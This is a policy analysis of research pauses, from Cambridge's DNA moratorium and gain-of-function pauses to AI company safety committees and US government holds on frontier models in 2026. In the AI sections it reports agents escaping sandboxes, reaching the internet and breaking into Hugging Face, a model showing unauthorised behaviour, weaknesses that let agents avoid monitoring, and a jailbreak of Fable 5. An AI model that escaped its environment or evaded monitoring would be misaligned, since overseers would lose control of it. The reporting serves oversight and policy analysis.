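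The board had no permanent role and lay dormant until November 1980, when the council revived it to study commercial manufacturing with the same techniques, according to McKibben's *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (1980). The city's power to delay later gained a time limit. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), changes to the federal guidelines need the approval of the city's health commissioner, but they count as approved if the commissioner does not act within sixty days. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing those guidelines altogether in a *Request for Comment*, so the limit may soon matter, though it isn't clear that a replacement would count as a change under the ordinance.

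### Pauses in gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other agent in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease, often to learn how it might evolve in nature. Since 2012, researchers or the US government have paused some of this work three times.

#### The researchers' own pause, 2012

The dispute began when two teams adapted H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year, then declared it over, saying that they had explained the benefits of the work and that governments had had time to review it.

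In November 2012, during the pause, Anthony Fauci, who headed NIH's infectious disease institute, wrote that scientists had a duty to address public concerns but that the time this took could "delay or even immobilize" important experiments. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of the research, replies in *The Fauci factor* (2026) that nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis before the experiments. On that view, the scientists were complaining about delays from a review they should have carried out earlier.

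#### The funding pause, 2014 to 2017

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. It asked researchers already funded for such work to pause voluntarily. The pause had no end date, but the head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed to protect public health or national security. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

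During the pause, the government commissioned a long assessment of risks and benefits and got recommendations from an advisory board of scientists and security experts. The board reported in May 2016, and the White House issued guidance the following January. In December 2017 the health department adopted a framework under which a panel would review the riskiest proposals before NIH funded them, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. The panel could only advise, so the final decision stayed with the funders. The framework has had limited reach because officials referred very few projects to the panel in its first years.

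Wain-Hobson also criticizes the assessment, saying it mostly discussed biological risks and never weighed them against the supposed benefits. Even so, the pause forced the government to set out its conditions for funding the work, which it had not done before for most of these experiments.

#### The order of 2025 and its missed deadline

Before the next pause, institutions had prepared for a broader 2024 policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Until they finished, agencies were to suspend federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. NIH withdrew its version of the 2024 policy two days later, and in June it gave institutions 12 days to search their projects for work that might qualify, according to Elliott (2025).

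The White House missed the deadline of 2 September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH until August, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay. He wanted strict limits and feared they would never come. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and the government published it eight days later.

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* made the suspension last "at least until" the policy was complete. The officials responsible therefore faced no consequence for being late, while researchers had to wait through each extra month.

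The policy didn't end the suspension either. Under the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension continues until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up a single independent review body. The document gives agencies 180 days to issue the guidance in one part and 120 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of changes to research rules, still listed the work as paused and advised institutions to keep checking for guidance.

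Once the system is running, the burden of proof will fall on the researchers. The government won't fund research that meets its definition of "dangerous". If a project might meet it, the researchers must submit a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to ensure that they do no dangerous work. The review body then makes a recommendation, within 90 days "to the extent practicable", and the agency decides. Because the project can't get federal money without the review, a slow review blocks it.

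Scientists will also have to review their own projects. If an experiment may have become dangerous, they must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to report it can lose federal research money for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded work, so a laboratory with enough private money could avoid the federal review.

### Pauses that produced rules

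| Pause | Announced length | Actual length | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 1976 | Three months | About six months | A city ordinance |
| Flu researchers, 2012 | 60 days | One year | The researchers ended it themselves |
| US funding, 2014 | None | 38 months | A federal review panel |
| US funding, 2025 | At least until a policy due in 120 days | More than 18 months so far | A ban on some work, with guidance still to come |

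The flu researchers' pause comes closest to having simply lapsed. They had started it and could end it, and they had given nobody the job of writing rules for all such experiments. The US government published a procedure for funding H5N1 work soon afterwards, but it was narrow, and less than two years later the government imposed its own pause on a wider range of viruses. In Cambridge, by contrast, the council voted for the moratorium and, at the same meeting, appointed a board to recommend rules. The board answered to people who could pass them.

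All three pauses with an announced length or a deadline lasted at least twice as long as planned. Four well-known cases are too few to give a general rate, but a proposer who agrees to a short pause should probably ask what happens if the work isn't finished. The formal models suggest that more time is worth having if people learn from it. Cambridge's extension produced a report. If Nickels is right, officials already had what they needed to write the policy by September 2025, so they learned little in the extra months.

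#### Whether open-ended pauses stop useful work

Many microbiologists object that broad pauses also stop research that protects people. The American Society for Microbiology complained in July 2026 that the new policy covers wide categories of work the country needs to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. NTI, a group that works to prevent biological catastrophes, welcomed parts of the 2025 order in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* but warned that it threatened crucial research.

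Wain-Hobson replies that the most dangerous experiments have never delivered the benefit their supporters promised. The flu work was supposed to help scientists prepare for the next pandemic, but a coronavirus caused it instead. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) he welcomes the ban and the responsibility it puts on the scientists in charge of each project.

Both sides may be right about different experiments. The ferret studies are a small part of the work that the 2025 suspension could cover. Their poor record at prediction does not justify delaying a vaccine project that a cautious official has flagged. Exemptions help with such delays, as they did after 2014, but an official must be willing to sign them.

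The order could have reduced the harm from the missed deadline by letting the 2024 policy take effect once the 120 days ran out. Research could then have resumed in September 2025 under rules that institutions had already prepared for. But the White House thought those rules too weak, and anyone who preferred them would have had a reason to stall the replacement.

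## AI companies' safety boards and self-imposed pauses

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a safety committee that can delay the release of a new model, but there is no public record of it doing so. The pauses that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic announced in 2026 were the companies' own decisions, like the flu researchers' pause of 2012, which the researchers could end when they liked.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

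OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in 2024 and turned it into an oversight committee of the board that September. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair. The other members were the retired general Paul Nakasone, the former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee that year.

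OpenAI says its safety committee will, "along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", including "having the authority ...". This leaves open whether the committee can delay a release alone. If it needs the rest of the board to agree, it is closer to an adviser. It is also unclear who judges whether the concerns have been addressed, and there is no procedure for an override.

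The committee depends on the company for much of its information. Company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, though it also talks to the safety and security teams. A reviewer in this position may learn little during a hold that management doesn't already know.

The committee's other main power is approving the safety framework that sets the criteria for launching a model. This power may matter more, because it lets the committee affect every release without delaying any. The committee also reviewed the criteria and test results for o1, which OpenAI launched in September 2024.

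In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may have used its power privately, or management may have fixed problems before the committee had to act.

### What the 2025 agreements changed

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, counted 20 of them.

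Delaware's statement seems to describe a stronger power than the 2024 text. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the committee may "oversee and review" OpenAI's technology and can stop the release of a new product. Like the FDA's clinical hold, that would be a veto in practice unless somebody can override it. But Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed the committee's existing powers, which he described more weakly as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". His spoken remark counts for less than an official statement, but he is the person who would have to use the power.

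The agreements only partly separated the committee from the company it reviews. Kolter, the committee's chair, sits on the nonprofit's board and may observe the company's board meetings, but he isn't one of the company's directors. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the company's board within a year of the recapitalization. The second director doesn't have to be on the committee, so OpenAI could comply even if every committee member except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

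In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined both the nonprofit's board and the committee. His technical background should make the committee less dependent on management to interpret test results. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the public to judge AI companies by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which is difficult while the committee's decisions are secret.

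Perhaps the most important concession is that the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide questions of safety and security. As Not For Private Gain points out, this means they can't weigh shareholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of a hold, the directors would have to ignore the $300 million in lost sales, at least as a loss to shareholders. They could still argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to carry out its mission, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the mission or shareholders' interests had decided the matter.

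The nonprofit also received about 26 percent of the company, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), so a hold that reduced the company's value by 1 percent would cost the nonprofit about $1.3 billion. OpenAI did not respond when reporters asked what safeguards would protect the nonprofit's independence.

Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in how OpenAI governs itself, which would make it harder for the company to abolish the committee quietly. The right to notice doesn't include the power to block those changes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff, but that the commitments might have no effect in practice.

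### Earlier boards at OpenAI

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, once had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve important uses of OpenAI's models before launch. In late 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the claim public in 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then acknowledged that some tests had included results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

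A review body can't delay a launch it doesn't know about. The European Commission can fine companies that merge before it approves the deal, as it tried to do with Illumina, but there is no public sign that the joint board could penalise Microsoft. According to Kokotajlo, the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it found out.

#### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had much more than a power to delay, because it could dismiss the chief executive. On Friday 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. By Monday Microsoft had offered him a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him. Investors pressed for his return too. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that he was coming back as chief executive, and most of the directors who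 had voted to remove him lost their seats. (D'Angelo, who kept his, later joined the safety committee.)

Nobody formally overruled the directors. They could have refused to give way, but the company might then have lost nearly all its staff. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares, which the dismissal had put at risk. Staff and investors who can leave can therefore defeat even a body with the power to decide, if that body needs them more than they need it.

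A law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, and the dispute wasn't over releasing a particular model. Holding back one release would also provoke much less resistance than removing a popular chief executive. But the episode complicates an argument made by Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit board did try to use its control in 2023, and the attempt failed within five days.

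### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 followed an accident in July, when its AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. On 18 August the company said that for two weeks it had paused some of the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

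OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI classed its new model Astra as its first with "Critical" cyber capabilities (*Path to Astra*). With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later.

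The August pause was short, but OpenAI added expensive safeguards before the release, which is the kind of improvement a reviewer would hope for from a pause. It is less reassuring that the company was rewriting its safety rules while deciding whether to release a model under them.

#### Eleven days in September

The next pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and restricted their internal use. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Associated Press (2026). It set no date and published no test for resuming, so the pause would end when OpenAI was satisfied.

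The September pause has ended. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start on 20 September. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is hard to square with the other reports and may be a slip for the 20th.)

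OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to the company, some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents found and barred internet access during frontier training. The agents also found a security flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use. If this account is right, the pause was valuable by the standard of the formal models, because what the company learned changed what it did next.

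The outside evidence is more mixed. On 22 October, the research groups METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training about three weeks earlier.

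#### A model held back from release

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The Associated Press calls the decision a delay and attributes it to concerns from OpenAI's researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes it as a choice not to release the model. OpenAI has not announced a date or test for a later release, so it is hard to say which description is right.

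Neither Jain's statement nor the Associated Press report mentions the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have been involved, and the bar Jain referred to may come from rules the committee approved. But OpenAI presented the decision as management's own.

### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the promise. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Because Anthropic had made the rule itself, it could remove it without anyone else's consent.

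One reader put numbers on a reasonable argument against promising to stop alone, in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If a careful company has an 80 percent chance of developing advanced AI safely and its rivals have a 60 percent chance, the world is worse off when the careful company stops and the others carry on. This argument applies to dropping out of the race. It has much less force against the pauses that companies have actually made, because a short delay may leave a company roughly where it was.

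Anthropic held back a model that year even though it had dropped the promise. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had withheld its powerful Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is critical of Anthropic, quotes his statement and notes that he made it months after the delay.

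During the summer, Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Models from several companies had escaped their test environments, and some had broken into real systems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

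#### The announcement of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced several more delays in an essay that also proposed new laws. According to the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January for its next model. This delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic can extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. News reports sometimes conflated the delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six weeks to the release of a new model.

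Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It set no end date for the pause. The company also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the pretraining delay. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. Scripps News reports that the company moved technical staff to this work and was setting up new computing systems to protect the weights.

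In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The delay could set Anthropic back much less if it had other work for the same computers. One of StanislavKrym's readers suggested that the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

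#### The 14-day wait

Under Anthropic's other new rule, the company waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier company.

The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human involvement. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers thought AI assistance was much of the reason.

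A two-week delay is probably a small sacrifice. Researchers can keep using the previous model, so the company loses only the new model's advantage over the old one. If a new frontier model arrived every three months, the delay would remove about 15 percent of the time in which that advantage could help. The loss would grow if models arrived more often or improved more each time.

How much the wait helps depends on what people do during it, and a finding on day 13 would probably come too late unless management extended it. As Tech Trenches points out, the company also decides what counts as capability research and what is exempt as safety research. The two can be hard to separate, since better tools for testing a model may also help people improve it.

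| Company | Announced in 2026 | What it held back | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic | 31 August | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | By 25 September | Training, evaluation and some use of its most capable models | OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards (training resumed on 1 October) |
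| OpenAI | 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Meeting OpenAI's own bar |
| Anthropic | October, after the fact | Release of Mythos | Ended in June |
| Anthropic | 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Better misuse classifiers |
| Anthropic | 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress, in January at the earliest |
| Anthropic | 30 November | Use of new models to build more capable ones | 14 days after training |

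As far as the public statements show, management decided on every hold in the table and could end it without anyone else's agreement. The table leaves out the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, which involved the government.

### What outsiders can check

Most of this information comes from the companies. Outsiders rarely know a company's planned dates, so they usually can't measure delays. They can see whether a model is on sale, but not when a company starts to train one.

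Anthropic's stock market listing provides some indirect evidence that its delay was real. According to the blog Tech Trenches, the company told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even the blog's sceptical author believes that Anthropic did reschedule something. The decision was therefore at least five weeks old when Amodei announced it.

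The share price is less informative. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a serious loss. But the stock was also joining major indexes at the close of trading that day, so index funds had to buy it. Anthropic had also released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so it had new products to sell during the delay.

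Anthropic also had reasons to appear careful. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. The signalling models imply that a pretraining delay outsiders cannot observe is weak evidence of commitment, even if it is real and expensive.

Embedded evaluators could improve this. Anthropic has given outside groups, including METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, what it calls "employee-like access". METR has examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to estimate the pace of development, so it could presumably confirm when a training run began. However, the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their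 intellectual property.

### Would a reviewer have succeeded?

In 2026, OpenAI gave up a planned release, and Anthropic says it held Mythos back for about four months. No law required either decision, and Anthropic had already dropped its own promise to pause. One could conclude that AI companies don't need a separate reviewer, since management proved willing to hold back valuable products.

But these holds mostly dealt with problems that would also have hurt the companies. Customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, and a company whose agents break into other people's systems can expect lawsuits and investigations. Stronger security for model weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. There is no public record of management giving way to a safety committee over a profitable release that would mostly harm other people, which is where a separate reviewer matters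 most.

The committee may still have some power. Ministers soften some bills to avoid a delay in the House of Lords, and OpenAI's management may likewise hold back a model because it expects the committee to object. Because the committee operates in secret, outsiders could not tell whether it has this influence or simply approves everything.

Altman's return in 2023 suggests that staff would be important in an open conflict between a safety committee and management. Employees sided with management then, when their jobs and shares were at risk. In September 2026, OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. A committee that shared its researchers' concerns would be in a much stronger position than the 2023 board if it explained its reasons better.

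Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage that thezvi quotes. OpenAI could make its Safety and Security Committee easier to judge without revealing trade secrets. The committee could publish yearly totals, as CFIUS does, of the releases it reviewed and delayed, and report whether anyone had overruled it. With only a few major releases a year, people might guess which model was delayed, but that seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of knowing whether the committee has ever used its power against management's wishes.

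## Government holds on AI models in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic could end their own pauses whenever they liked, but in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline and asked OpenAI to delay the full release of another. Weeks earlier, President Trump had issued an order that expressly disclaimed any licensing of new AI models, so officials had to find other ways to make the companies wait.

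### The order of 2 June

The government could already examine most leading models before their release, though companies took part voluntarily. In May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give early access to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

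Officials considered going further after April, when an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing models much as the FDA approves drugs. Technology companies and other White House officials objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

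The plan got weaker with each draft. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early version would have made the review mandatory. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft that Trump rejected in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, and only if the developer agrees.

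The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, but the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that they may be unable to tell in advance because they can't see the criteria.

The 30-day window starts when a developer gives the government access to the model. After it ends, the order gives officials no power to refuse the release. But the model goes first to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together, and only later to the public. The 30-day limit doesn't cover the partner stage, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

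The cut from 90 days to 30 may matter less than it seems, because a company that hands over its model while still preparing the launch might lose no time. But for a company that releases a new model every three months and wants to ship each one as soon as it is ready, a 90-day window would be as long as the gap between releases.

The order imposes no penalty for staying out. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a company that declines may still find it harder to win government contracts or to become a trusted partner itself. A developer with no federal business could ignore that risk, but the largest developers probably couldn't. Ten days later, Anthropic learned that the government had a much stronger power to use against it.

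### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as its strongest cybersecurity model. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

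The Commerce Department acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, raised concerns about a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The administration held that Anthropic had failed to take the warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. The company complained that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already publicly known.

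Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which get a model to do one forbidden thing, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow one were enough to recall a model, almost no company could release a new model. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

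Anthropic (2026) later reported that other models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the ban did little to keep this ability from anyone, though nearly all of the technical detail comes from Anthropic. Still, if an innocent-looking request gets past a filter and exposes a minor flaw, officials may reasonably want to know whether a similar request would expose a major one. That would justify a few days of testing, but hardly an indefinite ban.

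#### The terms of release

Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it was the more powerful model. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access. Fable 5 stayed off the market, presumably because Commerce could choose who used Mythos 5 but not who used a public product.

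Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them before others report them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to The Free Press Journal. The newspaper reports that, according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If they thought that of the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why the model had to come off the market while Anthropic improved them.

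### Delay, veto or bargaining

The controls had the form of a veto. A licence requirement, like an FDA clinical hold, doesn't expire by itself, so if Commerce had done nothing, foreigners would still be without Fable 5. Commerce imposed the ban, judged Anthropic's response and lifted the ban without needing any other body's agreement.

The ban lasted 18 days, and the government used the time to bargain. The new filter dealt with the jailbreak that had prompted the directive. The promises about future models went further, and no flaw in Fable 5 required them. A defender of the deal could reply that Anthropic itself expects more jailbreaks, so a lasting commitment to find and report them is worth more than one repaired filter. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which is a broader aim than fixing a jailbreak.

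Anthropic considered the danger trivial but probably made concessions because the hold had no end date and the company was losing business on its newest products. The government was under some pressure too, because American companies and foreign allies had been using the models to defend their networks. This may be why the approved organisations didn't have to wait for the rest of the deal.

Anthropic changed its product and made commitments, so it didn't outlast the hold in the usual sense. When Commerce lifted the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, so the government can renew the hold any number of times.

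#### What a longer ban would have needed in law

The June order could not have supported a longer ban, because under section 3(c) its provisions on frontier models do not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system by order anyway without authority from an existing or new statute.

Officials could use existing export law at once. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreigner inside the United States. The Act sets no time limit on the requirement. It also exempts these decisions from most ordinary court review of agency action, although a company can still challenge a decision as unconstitutional.

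Export law doesn't stop an American from using an American product at home. The directive cut US citizens off from Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. With a few months to prepare, Anthropic could probably have built nationality checks and resumed sales to Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need such controls. These checks would have narrowed the ban, though Anthropic would still have had to run the model without its foreign engineers.

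Anthropic could also have argued in court that answering a foreigner's question doesn't export the model, since the customer never receives its weights. A judge might have rejected this, particularly in a case about national security. But to keep Fable 5 from Americans permanently, the government would almost certainly have needed a new law, such as one granting a blocking power now under discussion.

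### GPT-5.6: waiting on request

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had planned to open the model to everyone that day. He called the change "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the green light for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI launched the model the next day.

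The delay was 13 days, which is short for a government review, but OpenAI described the reviews as unsustainable, according to Axios. A company has reason to object to making them routine. Four releases a year with a 13-day wait each would add up to more than seven weeks of delay, and the company would struggle to promise customers a launch date without knowing how long officials would take.

No law obliged OpenAI to agree. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation published on the day of the limited release, likewise describes the voluntary programme as an involuntary system of prior approval.

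The timing supports this reading but doesn't prove it. OpenAI was already discussing its plans with the government and had signed a contract to provide AI on the Defense Department's classified systems, so it might have agreed even if Commerce had not acted against Anthropic. Still, officials had just shown what they could do to a company they believed hadn't listened. CFIUS gets more time from foreign investors in much the same way.

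### The framework since August

The June order gave officials 60 days to write the detailed rules for voluntary reviews. The White House says they finished on time, and on 4 August it went through the rules with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House decided to show the rules only to companies that take part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). They were still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* which models the rules cover and who has seen them.

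Companies that weren't at the preview have to decide whether to join a process whose rules they can't read. Open-source developers were largely absent, and Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this favours the big companies. A coalition from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the rules.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it and might help attackers. But officials could keep the test secret and still publish a rough threshold based on computing power or capability, as Tech Policy Press suggests, so developers would know whether to expect a review. They could also publish the time limits and the rules on who may extend them without revealing anything about the test.

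| Model | What the government did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, then imposed export controls | Back on sale after 18 days of controls |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited first release | Broad launch 13 days later |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received early access from Google | Google disclosed the early access on 21 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed it under the voluntary framework | OpenAI began the release in September |
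| Mythos 5.1 | Asked to test new models before British officials did | Anthropic supplied it only to US organisations at first |

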